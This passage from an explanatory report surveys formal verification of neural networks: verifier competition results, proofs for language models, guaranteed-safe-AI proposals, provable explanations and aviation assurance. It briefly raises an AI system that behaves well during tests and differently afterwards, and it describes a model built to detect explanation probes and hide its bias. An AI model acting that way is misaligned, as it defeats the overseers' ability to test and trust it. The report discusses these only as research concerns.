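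Transformers are especially hard to bound because of attention, which lets each token draw information from others. The network turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To score how much one token should draw on another, it multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, adds the products and divides the total by a fixed number. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the values.

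An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. Suppose that one number in a query, q, and the matching number in a key, k, can each be anything from −r to r. The tightest linear bounds on their product together give:

r|q + k| − r² ≤ qk ≤ r² − r|q − k|

When q and k are both 0, their product is 0, but the bounds allow anything from −r² to r². In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each query has 64 numbers per attention unit, or "head", and the fixed number that divides the score is 8, the square root of 64. The error in a score can therefore reach 64r²/8 = 8r² in either direction, which is 1 when r is about 0.35. Softmax raises e, about 2.7, to the power of each score before it rescales the results, so overestimating one token's score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens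 by about 2.7. The next layer starts from these looser bounds and adds errors of its own.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) singles out these products as a reason that transformers are extremely difficult to verify. Earlier methods used fixed bounds that minimize the average gap for each product. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026) makes the bounds adjustable, much as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. Its method proved many properties that existing methods could not, and its advantage in tightness grew with network depth.

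Trained attention heads also react sharply to small changes. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) reports bounds for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts of about 20 tokens. For these heads, the bounds improve fastest as the perturbation to each token's vector shrinks below about 0.4% of the vector's length. The bounds cover one head at a time, so they do not prove anything about the model's answer.

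### When the verifier is wrong

A proof gives no assurance if the program that produced it has a bug. In the main track, eight of the 13 verifiers received penalties.

| Verifier | Penalties | Where most of them arose |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic problems with known answers (14) |
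| ACT | 10 | Distorted digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Logic problems with known answers (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Problems with hidden counterexamples (1) |

These figures count false proofs together with cases where a verifier correctly reported that a counterexample existed but failed to supply a valid one. Agate's developer blamed much of its poor result on a last-minute bug that caused such failures. False proofs are more dangerous because they could persuade a company to use a faulty network.

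The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers check the claimed counterexample and accept it only if it works. A verifier is therefore not penalised for a false proof unless another verifier finds a counterexample. ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Nobody refuted any of these claims, but the α,β-CROWN team, which made the problems, warns that they may not expose false proofs because it removed most images with counterexamples. ACT was penalised on seven of the eight distorted-digit problems that had counterexamples, so its perfect score on the transformers is weak evidence that it can verify them.

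Tests with known answers are more revealing. One set has 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the problems have a solution. Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this set. Passing such tests is good evidence that a verifier works, but it is still evidence from testing, which verification was supposed to replace.

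The competition also rewards correct answers reached without proof. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, but SobolBox still got full marks on two sets of problems.

Rounding can make it unclear whether an answer is wrong. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below 1 and the highest possible output is 0.99995. The property is true, but an input that gives 0.99995 would count as a counterexample if the organisers allowed an error of 0.0001. Under earlier rules, a proof and a counterexample could both have been correct for the same problem. In 2026, a counterexample had to lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers ran the network on it themselves. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the property, the verifier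 still earned its points, but the result could not count against another verifier's proof.

The organisers admit that this is a compromise, since their own run of the network also rounds numbers. Many verifiers reason as if arithmetic were exact, but deployed networks round numbers, so a proof with a very small margin may fail in practice. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. That program could be much simpler than the verifier, and so less likely to contain bugs.

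### Proofs about language models

In safeNLP, the competition's only set of problems about written language, the networks to verify are two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The problems do not cover Sentence-BERT, the language model that first turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The classifiers take a 30-number version of the embedding as input. One classifier detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions, where bad advice from a chatbot could do harm.

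To build a specification, the designers took a sentence that the classifier should accept and produced many variants with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing. They then drew the smallest box containing the embeddings of all these variants. The verifier had to prove that the classifier accepts every point in the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

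Neither result translates directly into a statement about sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence. A proof covers the variants the designers generated, but another harmless rewording could fall outside the box. Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues, who developed the method behind safeNLP, call this mismatch the "embedding gap" in *NLP Verification* (2025). The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which could give two similar sentences very different embeddings.

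Researchers can avoid part of this gap by listing the permitted words. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Robin Jia and colleagues let every word in a text change to any of several similar words. A text of 20 words with five alternatives each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. The researchers used interval bounds to train models that were provably robust to all such substitutions. These models classified about 75% of film reviews correctly under the worst substitutions an attack could find. They were much smaller and simpler than a modern chatbot, and only had to choose between a few labels.

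Results for whole language models are more recent. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a method for proving that GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, keeps the same top choice for the next token when the numbers representing its input change slightly. Calculating how the scores of all 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary depend on the input was intractable, so the analysis concentrated on a smaller group of tokens. For changes of up to 0.002, the method guaranteed the same top choice for 20 of 50 inputs.

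That guarantee may not cover a single actual change of wording, because replacing one word with another typically changes these numbers by much more than 0.002. The method also multiplies part of its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it guaranteed 54% of the inputs, but an attack then changed the model's choice in two supposedly guaranteed cases. The researchers raised the factor to 2 and saw no further failures. If they need attacks to find a large enough factor, the result depends on testing as well as proof.

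A chatbot's reply consists of hundreds of tokens, and each one affects those that follow. Even a perfect proof about the next token would not cover the rest of the reply. Checking every possible input is infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of only 20 tokens. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness, which means they often return no answer.

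Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, the team behind NeuralSAT, published *ZonoGPT* with Thanh Le in September 2026. It works towards representing sets of inputs in a way that would suit large GPT models. Many chatbots have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2, so such methods would have to scale much further to handle them.

### What a specification leaves out

These proofs are also limited to what someone has written into the specification, and faster verifiers would not change that. Most proofs about image classifiers concern small changes to pixel values. They do not show that the answer is right, that the system treats people fairly or that it can handle an unfamiliar input.

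Certified accuracy is partly a test result. Each proof covers slightly altered versions of one test image, and the percentage predicts performance on new images only if they resemble the test set. A hospital that ran a verifier on every new scan would still not learn whether the chest-scan network described earlier relies on a clinic's scanner mark.

A proof can even guarantee a wrong answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered images, staying within the distance that a proof covered, until people saw them as a different class. The network provably kept its original answer, which was now wrong. The specification had wrongly assumed that no permitted change could alter the correct answer.

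Researchers have tried specifications that are closer to real disturbances. One set of competition problems covers the small changes in an image caused by moving a camera. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties in this set, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. In the distorted-digit problems, a second neural network generates slanted versions of each digit, and the verifier proves that the classifier recognises all of them. The proof applies to real slanted handwriting only to the extent that the second network reproduces it accurately.

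Some kinds of fairness are easier to specify. A lender could require that a model give the same answer for two applicants who differ only in sex. The competition's new file format supports properties of this kind, which compare two runs of the same network. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models by proving that their outputs stay consistent when gender-related words change. But a lending model that meets the lender's requirement could still treat women worse if it relies on something that differs between the sexes on average, such as part-time work. A verifier cannot determine whether that would be unfair, because that is a question about lending.

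Truthfulness is even harder to verify, because proving that a chatbot never states a falsehood would require a formal definition of which possible sentences are true. Surveys suggest that wrong answers are a common concern about AI, but no existing specification for a chatbot comes close to covering them.

Formal verification is better suited to physical systems. In one set of problems, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and the specification limits how far its predictions can break the rules on voltage and power flow. Engineers already had the equations and the limits, so they could specify what they cared about directly. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties in this set and found counterexamples to six others.

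### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending this approach from single networks to the effects of AI on the world. The co-authors include Wing and Szegedy, whose work on trustworthiness and adversarial examples appears earlier. In their plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

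Suppose, for example, a large AI model proposes new settings for a power grid every few minutes. The world model consists of the equations for power flow and a range of possible demand. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of overloading a line. The AI model must supply a proof with each proposal, and a simple program applies the settings only if the proof is valid.

In this arrangement, the proof covers the settings the AI model proposes, so nobody has to verify the model itself, which could have a trillion parameters and be completely opaque. Supporters see this as a way around the limits on network size. They also argue that tests cannot rule out rare failures, and that a very capable system might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. A proof about its actions would hold in both cases.

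Andrew Dickson makes the sceptics' case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody can describe most of the dangers people fear from AI accurately enough in symbols. Predicting whether a new molecule will harm people, for instance, would require a far better model of the human body than biologists have. Even with a good model, engineers would need detailed measurements of the situation where the system will act. Dickson adds that a proof about a physical machine is valid only while the machine matches its description, so someone has to keep inspecting it.

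Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models. A bridge designer does not know the exact strength of every beam, so they allow a margin for error. A world model could likewise include uncertainty, and a monitor could switch to a simple backup system when events depart from the model. This answer works well for power grids, where the margins are well understood, but less well for biology, where a model that allowed for everything scientists don't know would probably rule out almost every useful action.

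Another reply is that AI could do much of the work of building models and finding proofs. Vibecheck gives this some support, since a small team with an AI program nearly matched a verifier that several universities had developed over years. Vibecheck also received no penalties in the main track. But its developers were working on problems with clear rules for what counted as a correct answer. There would be no such rules for checking a world model written by an AI program, so people would have to judge whether the model left out something important.

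The sceptics' objection is strongest for chatbots, whose effects depend on how people respond to what they read. No one has a mathematical model that predicts whether a piece of advice will lead a particular person to harm. A company could still require proofs for some of what a chatbot produces, such as computer code with a precise specification, but not for its conversations.

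## Proving that an explanation is correct

A robustness proof guarantees that a network's answer stays the same near one input but doesn't explain the answer. Developers often explain answers with a heat map, which marks the parts of the input that apparently mattered most. Heat maps can be as sensitive to small changes as the networks they explain.

### Fragile and manipulated explanations

The simplest heat map uses the gradient, giving more importance to pixels where a slight change would alter the network's score faster. Suppose that a network takes two pixels, x and y, with values between 0 and 1. It computes y + ReLU(x − y), which equals the larger value, and reports a tumour if the result is above 0.3. At x = 0.51 and y = 0.50, only x affects the score, so x gets all the importance. If x falls to 0.49, the score only moves from 0.51 to 0.50 and the network still reports a tumour, but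 the heat map now gives all the importance to y.

Large networks have a great many such switching points. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for them deliberately. Their attack looks for a perturbation δ that solves:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label

Here I(x) is the heat map for the image x, and D measures how much two heat maps differ. One version of the attack lowers the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another moves the centre of the heat map as far as possible, and another shifts importance to a region the attacker chooses.

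Researchers tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network classified correctly, using three common kinds of heat map and up to 300 attack steps per image. Changing pixel values by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale moved the heat maps to areas that a person would not consider relevant, while the label stayed the same. Even random changes of that size left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. Random noise rarely changes a network's answer, as an earlier section explained, so a heat map can be much less stable than the prediction it is supposed to explain.

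A manipulated explanation could do harm even when the prediction is right. A doctor might use a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an attacker shifted the highlighted area without changing the prediction, there would be no wrong label to alert anyone.

The owner of a model can manipulate explanations. Some methods, such as LIME and SHAP, change an input in many ways, record the model's outputs, and summarise them. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that an owner can build a biased model that detects these artificial inputs and treats them fairly, while still discriminating against real people. The explanation then describes the model's behaviour on the artificial inputs and hides the bias.

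Adversarial training helps to some extent. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), robust networks tend to produce heat maps in which the image's structures are visible. But a heat map that looks sensible to a person may still be wrong about what the network used.

### Explanations that come with a guarantee

An abductive explanation makes a claim that a verifier can prove or refute. It is a set of input features which, once fixed at their actual values, guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. If S is the set and x is the input, the condition is:

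f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every z

On the left-hand side, the features in S come from x and the others from z, which can be any input. S must also be minimal, meaning the guarantee would fail if any feature were removed.

Suppose that a lender approves a loan if 2a + b + c ≥ 3. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no: a is a steady income, b is a long credit history and c is an address in a favoured district. An applicant with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 scores exactly 3, so the lender approves the loan. To find an explanation, free each feature in turn:

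- Free c. The total is 3 or 4, so the answer is always "approve". The address is irrelevant and stays free.
- Free b as well. If b and c are both 0, the total is 2 and the answer changes, so b has to be fixed.
- Free a, with b fixed again and c still free. If a is 0, the total is at most 2 and the answer changes, so a has to be fixed too.

This leaves {a, b}. The applicant got the loan because of her income and credit history, and would have got it wherever she lived. A heat map based on the gradient of the total would give b and c equal importance for every applicant, because both have a weight of 1.

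The same procedure explains refusals. For an applicant with a steady income but neither of the other features, it gives {b, c}. The test that frees b also finds an input that changes the answer, in this case the same applicant with a long credit history. Such an input is called a counterfactual, and the applicant can learn from it what would have led to approval.

One decision can have several correct explanations. If a, b and c are all 1, both {a, b} and {a, c} guarantee approval. A lender that did not want to admit to favouring a district could give only the first. Its proof would still be valid, so a regulator would have to ask for all the explanations, or at least any that contain the address.

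The order in which features are tested can also affect the length of the explanation. *FAME* (2026) distinguishes a minimal explanation, from which nothing can be removed, from a minimum one, which has the fewest features. If the lender lowered its threshold to 2, a procedure that freed a first could return the explanation {b, c} for an applicant with all three features. This explanation is minimal but not minimum, because {a} alone would have been enough.

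### How VeriX uses a verifier

The loan rule has only eight possible inputs, so a person can check them all. For a neural network, a verifier has to do the checking. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, built a system that does this for images. They let the unlisted pixels change by at most ε, and not to any value at all:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S and differs elsewhere by at most ε

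VeriX checks the pixels one at a time. It uses a verifier to check whether the model's answer could change if the values of the current pixel and all those already found irrelevant changed together by up to ε. If the verifier proves that the answer could not change, VeriX marks the pixel as irrelevant. Otherwise, the pixel goes into the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample becomes a counterfactual. In an example with nine pixels checked in order, pixels 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 are found irrelevant. The explanation is {4, 5, 8}, with one counterfactual for each pixel.

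If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the system can keep that pixel in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be longer than necessary.

These explanations can include parts of the input that a person would overlook. For a handwritten 2, the VeriX explanation included some of the black background as well as the white stroke. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to check that certain areas are empty, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

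Such a method could expose the fault in the chest-scan network described earlier, which might rely on a mark left by one clinic's scanner. If erasing the mark would change the diagnosis, and ε is large enough to allow the erasure, every correct explanation must include at least part of the mark.

If a network is locally robust for the chosen ε, no pixel needs to be fixed, so the explanation is empty. To get an informative explanation, the user has to choose a larger ε, which usually makes the proofs slower.

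Later work mostly tries to make the explanations shorter and faster to compute. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents a successor called VeriX+ that does both, and *Slice and Explain* (2026) describes how bounds on a network's neurons can speed up the tests.

### Explaining resistance to one dangerous mistake

A car that mistakes a stop sign for a "no passing" sign may do little harm, but one that mistakes it for a 60 km/h limit could kill someone. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a system that lets the user specify the dangerous wrong label. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the score for that label. Starting from the top of the ranking, it then looks for the longest list of pixels that it can prove could all change by up to ε without the wrong label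 scoring higher than the correct one.

VeriX fixes the pixels listed in an explanation and lets the others change, while ViTaX does the opposite. For an image of a stop sign, a ViTaX explanation guarantees that small changes to the listed pixels would not make the network mistake it for a speed limit sign.

ViTaX is faster because it needs far fewer proofs. With 16 pixels, it might test the top 16 and fail, then the top 8 and fail, then the top 4 and succeed, then 6 and fail, then 5 and succeed. Halving the range each time takes about ten proofs for a 784-pixel image of a digit, compared with 784 for VeriX.

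Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with VeriX and with adapted versions of LIME and Anchors, which estimate from samples which features are enough to preserve an answer. They used correctly classified images of handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 100 samples for the main evaluations. In another test, they kept the features each method listed, replaced the rest of the image with parts of images from the dangerous class, and counted how often the network did not output that class.

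| Method | Digits: features listed | Digits: seconds | Digits: danger avoided | Signs: features listed | Signs: seconds | Signs: danger avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 472 | 700 | 99% | 765 | 1,536 | 93% |
| ViTaX | 121 | 12 | 97% | 31 | 47 | 70% |
| LIME (adapted) | 44 | 3 | 93% | 47 | 5 | 60% |
| Anchors (adapted) | 42 | 4 | 94% | 75 | 9 | 56% |

The gain in speed is large, but the shorter lists are harder to interpret. A short list from ViTaX means that ViTaX could prove resistance to changes in only a few pixels. On a smaller digit network, lists averaged 130 pixels with an exact verifier and 111 with a faster, approximate one. The approximate verifier's lists are shorter because it could prove less, yet they rank as better explanations in the comparison.

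ViTaX also scored highest on a measure of how far the listed pixels could push the network towards the dangerous class. It scored 0.56 on digits and 0.78 on signs, compared with 0.16 and 0.10 for VeriX. This is unsurprising, because ViTaX chooses pixels for this property and VeriX does not.

The researchers used another verifier for networks of up to about 694,000 parameters, on which ViTaX took less than 70 seconds per digit. That verifier comes from a paper on probabilistic analysis, so its guarantees are probably statistical, like those of randomised smoothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether experts find these explanations useful. That matters because explanations can increase people's trust without improving their judgement.

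### Too long to read and too hard to find

VeriX's average explanation for a digit listed 472 of 784 pixels, or 60% of the image. Nobody could learn much from a list that long or from shading most of the image, so a correct explanation can leave a network almost as opaque as before. Abductive explanations are more promising for models with a few meaningful inputs, such as income and credit history.

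Finding the shortest explanation might help, but it is much harder than finding a minimal one. A 784-pixel image of a digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets of pixels, about 10²³⁶, and testing each set requires a proof that could take exponential time.

In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) use this difficulty to define "interpretable" mathematically, following a proposal by Pablo Barceló and colleagues. A type of model is interpretable by this definition if a computer can find explanations for it efficiently. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, meet this standard for several kinds of explanation. A program can find a minimal explanation for a tree in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Some of the same tasks are NP-hard for neural networks, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete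 problems described earlier. This supports the common belief that trees are easier to interpret, although a person still could not read a tree with a million branches.

### Inputs that never occur

Some of an abductive explanation's length comes from guarding against inputs that the model would never receive. Suppose a decision tree only has to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. An abductive explanation for a 0 lists pixels that guarantee the answer however the other pixels change, even if they form part of a picture of a cat. The explanation may then need pixels that would be unnecessary if the tree only ever received digits.

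Amir and colleagues add a second model, π, which outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. The guarantee then has to hold only where π outputs 1:

if π(x_S, z_rest) = 1, then f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x)

In the loan example, suppose that everyone with a long credit history also has a steady income. The explanation for the first applicant shrinks from {a, b} to {b}, because fixing her credit history now fixes her income. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it omits the feature with the largest weight. It would also be wrong for someone with a long credit history who had just lost their job, a case the restriction excludes.

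Restricting explanations to realistic inputs can make them much harder to compute. Recognising every realistic image of a 0 or 1 is harder than telling the two digits apart, and may require a large neural network even when a small tree can classify them. Amir and colleagues prove that the difficulty of explaining the detector π then dominates the difficulty of the whole task. For the tree that classifies digits, finding a minimal explanation goes from polynomial time to NP-hard. The new guarantee also depends on the detector, which is a black box and may misjudge which inputs are realistic.

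A simpler detector can avoid the extra computation. If decision trees can do both jobs, developers can combine them efficiently into a single tree. The same is possible for neural networks, but not for linear classifiers, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

Whether to exclude strange inputs depends on who supplies them. Images of cats are irrelevant to a machine that only scans printed forms, but a malware filter faces opponents who create inputs that have never occurred.

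### What digital computers cannot guarantee

These difficulties all concern time and length, but Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) argue in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* that for some problems, no digital computer could meet a basic condition for transparency, even with unlimited time and memory.

They start from algorithmic transparency, a principle in policy debates that requires the factors behind an automated decision to be visible to legislators, operators, users and the people affected. They argue that this is impossible unless the computer really calculates the function that describes the problem. If the result also depends on how the machine represents its numbers, a factor from outside the problem has influenced the decision.

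A digital computer cannot store most real numbers exactly. In the standard theory, a program receives a number x as a sequence of fractions r₁, r₂, r₃, …, where r_k is within 2⁻ᵏ of x. A function is computable if some program can use such approximations to calculate its output to any requested precision. Boche and colleagues prove that a function has a transparent digital implementation, in their sense, if and only if it is computable.

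Even a simple cut-off fails this test. Suppose a program has to output "approve" if x is at least 0 and "refuse" if x is below 0, and every approximation of x it receives is 0. However many it reads, x could be exactly 0 or a negative number too small to have shown up yet, so the program can never safely stop and answer.

Their main application is image reconstruction, as in MRI and CT scanning. A scanner records measurements y = Ax + e, where x is the image, A describes the scanner and e is noise. There are fewer measurements than unknown values, so many images fit the data. One standard method, basis pursuit, chooses the x that solves:

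minimise |x₁| + … + |x_N|, with ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ η

For any fixed tolerance η between 0 and 1/4, no digital program can solve this problem for every A and y. The proof shows that if such a program existed, it could also answer a yes-or-no question that is known to have no program that can always answer it. Accepting approximate answers doesn't help, because there is a limit to how close any program can get in every case.

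Boche and colleagues contrast this with an idealised analogue computer that handles real numbers exactly and could solve basis pursuit for real-valued data. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether it can be built, since physical noise may make exact calculation impossible. In their model, the machine also cannot compute square roots, which an ordinary computer can approximate to any precision.

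The argument makes several strong assumptions, including that the true problem involves real numbers of unlimited precision and that a single program must solve every case in a broad class with a guaranteed limit on its error. A narrower problem may have a transparent solution. Boche and colleagues also accept that society might adopt AI systems without such guarantees, for example if self-driving cars had fewer accidents than human drivers. They add that human intelligence would probably fail the same test.

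The paper's definition of transparency is far from the everyday one. The paper shows that a trained network with ordinary components, such as ReLUs, is itself computable, although a general procedure that always finds a network with the right answers may be impossible. A language model with a trillion parameters could therefore meet this definition and still be a black box, so the theorem does not explain why people find networks opaque.

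The follow-up paper *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that classification of real-valued inputs is typically not computable, and that no general training method can recover every real-valued network from examples. These barriers disappear when inputs and parameters can take only a fixed set of rounded values, which removes much of the obstacle for practical systems. However, no program can always choose the right rounded value for a real number, for the same reason that no program can always apply the cut-off at 0.

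Deployed networks already use rounded numbers, and an ordinary digital photograph has only 256 levels for each colour value. Computability theory therefore does not rule out proofs about such a network's answers or explanations.

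## From a proof to approval and trust

Few people can check a proof about a neural network, and an airline passenger would probably never hear that one existed. The proof can still affect the passenger's trust indirectly. Engineers specify a property and a verifier proves it. The manufacturer uses the proof in an argument that the whole product is safe, an authority or auditor accepts the argument, and other people learn of the approval from a certificate or label. People already fly in machines they don't understand, perhaps partly because regulators have approved them, so aviation is a good test of this process.

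### A classifier for objects on the runway

Airbus collected video from 400 flights over two years for a project on aircraft that could taxi, take off and land by themselves. It used some of this video to train a prototype network that recognises objects near a taxiing aircraft. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and other researchers from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to prove how much change to an image the network could withstand. They note that the network is not intended for real use.

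The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons. It labels grey images of 32 by 32 pixels as "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" or "negative" (no object). It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%. The researchers considered three kinds of change to each correctly classified image.

| Change | New value of a pixel x | Numbers that can vary | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | x plus a separate shift for each pixel, at most ε | 1,024 | ε up to 0.2 |
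| Brightness | x + b, with the same b for every pixel, at most β | 1 | β up to 0.5 |
| Contrast | μ + c(x − μ), with c within γ of 1 | 1 | γ up to 0.9 |

Here μ is a fixed mean pixel value, 0.2585. Raising the contrast moves every pixel away from μ, and lowering it moves them closer. With γ = 0.2, for example, a pixel of 0.6 can take any value between about 0.53 and 0.67.

The verifier, Marabou, accepts limits on a network's inputs but has no built-in way to represent brightness or contrast, so the researchers put an extra layer in front of the network. For brightness, this layer takes b as an additional input and adds it to every pixel. For contrast, c is the only input, and the layer multiplies it by each pixel's fixed distance from μ. If the pixels could vary as well, the layer would have to multiply two unknown numbers, which most verifiers cannot handle directly. The researchers could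 therefore combine noise with brightness, but not with contrast.

Each image had 30 combinations to check, from five noise levels and six brightness levels, including zero, and a single check could take up to about six hours. A proof for one combination also covers every smaller change, and a counterexample also applies to every larger one. By following the boundary between proofs and counterexamples, the researchers needed about 12 checks per image and deduced 59% of the results. A similar search for contrast avoided 62% of the checks. The noise and brightness analysis still ran out of time on 48 images.

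The network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce noise from a camera but cannot control the weather or the time of day.

Part of that result follows from the definitions. Noise with ε = 0.1 can brighten every pixel by 0.1, so a network that withstands all such noise must also withstand that brightening. Contrast changes of size γ move no pixel by more than about 0.74γ, so noise of the same size covers them too. At equal settings, the results for noise could therefore only be as bad as those for brightness and contrast, or worse. The verifier also looks for the worst possible pattern of noise, which a real camera would almost never produce. The result therefore does not show that camera noise would cause more mistakes on a runway than a change in daylight.

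### From the proof to a safety argument

The specification covers only small changes to images that the network classified correctly. It leaves out the 197 test images the network got wrong and every new image a camera would record in use. Even if the verifier had proved every property for all 1,145 correctly classified images, certified accuracy would have been 85.3%, which is far too low for a system that has to notice people on a runway.

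A bug in the verifier could make the proof wrong. Elboher and colleagues plan to use a version of Marabou that produces proofs, which would make the results more reliable. The network may also change after the proof. Engineers have to convert it to run on aircraft hardware, and if they round its weights to save memory, they create a slightly different network that the original proof does not cover.

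The manufacturer then has to connect the proof to the safety of the aircraft. Engineers do this with a safety argument, a type of assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true.

For the runway classifier, the main claim might be that the aircraft will not hit anything while taxiing. That claim depends on several others:

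- The camera sees each object early enough.
- Another program cuts out the right part of the picture.
- The classifier gives the object the right label.
- The warning reaches the pilots in time for them to stop.

A robustness proof supports only part of the third claim. If the camera is dirty or the pilots ignore the warning, the aircraft may hit something even though the proof is valid.

Kapusta and colleagues warn that separate teams can each approve their own part of a system and miss a danger that none of their reviews covers. In their example, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not consider that altered sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. Security testers look for familiar software faults and do not examine altered inputs either.

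A safety argument can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe.

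One way to strengthen the safety argument is to rely less on the network. Collins Aerospace demonstrated this approach with a network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation by one of the company's engineers, describes a separate program that assessed the network's plan and could switch to a conventional backup planner. The scenarios included a deliberately defective network. With this design, the safety argument rests mainly on the switching program and the backup, which engineers can check by more familiar methods.

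### What aviation regulators accept

The usual methods for approving aircraft software do not suit neural networks. Engineers normally trace each line of code to a requirement and show that their tests run all of it. Cofer points out that no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and that tests can easily exercise every part of a network without revealing unintended behaviour.

Testing the network's answers has a different limit. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that the true failure rate is p per hour and that engineers test for n hours without a failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, they need:

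(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

For p = 10⁻⁹, this means three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous testing with one aircraft. Proofs of local robustness do not establish this failure rate either, because they cover only inputs close to the chosen ones.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied what proofs could contribute in a report with Collins Aerospace, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), published in April 2023. The example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last, so that ground staff can plan maintenance. The verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe also includes three networks and three properties based on this task.

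The properties in the ForMuLA study included stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity means the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. A worn bearing does not repair itself, so stronger signs of wear should never lead the network to predict a longer life. Like the collision-avoidance properties described earlier, this requirement comes from the physical task and does not depend on a chosen image.

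According to EASA's summary, the project showed that formal methods could help meet several of the agency's objectives for approving networks, but that the tools would have to handle larger networks. Collins had an interest in a favourable result, since the project's goals, as listed in Cofer's slides, included getting formal methods accepted and establishing the company as a leader in the field.

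Cofer suggested that when a failure would have only minor effects, engineers could treat a network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For the most critical uses, he would start only with networks that have a small number of well-defined sensor readings as inputs, which would exclude the runway classifier, with its 1,024 pixels. He thought that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives, and that vision was one of the things networks did best but also the hardest to verify.

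EASA's guidance, Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, sets objectives for manufacturers and suggests ways to meet them. It expects manufacturers to show that a network is robust in adverse conditions by using test cases that include snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples. It calls formal methods promising for this objective but says they appear to be limited to "local evaluations".

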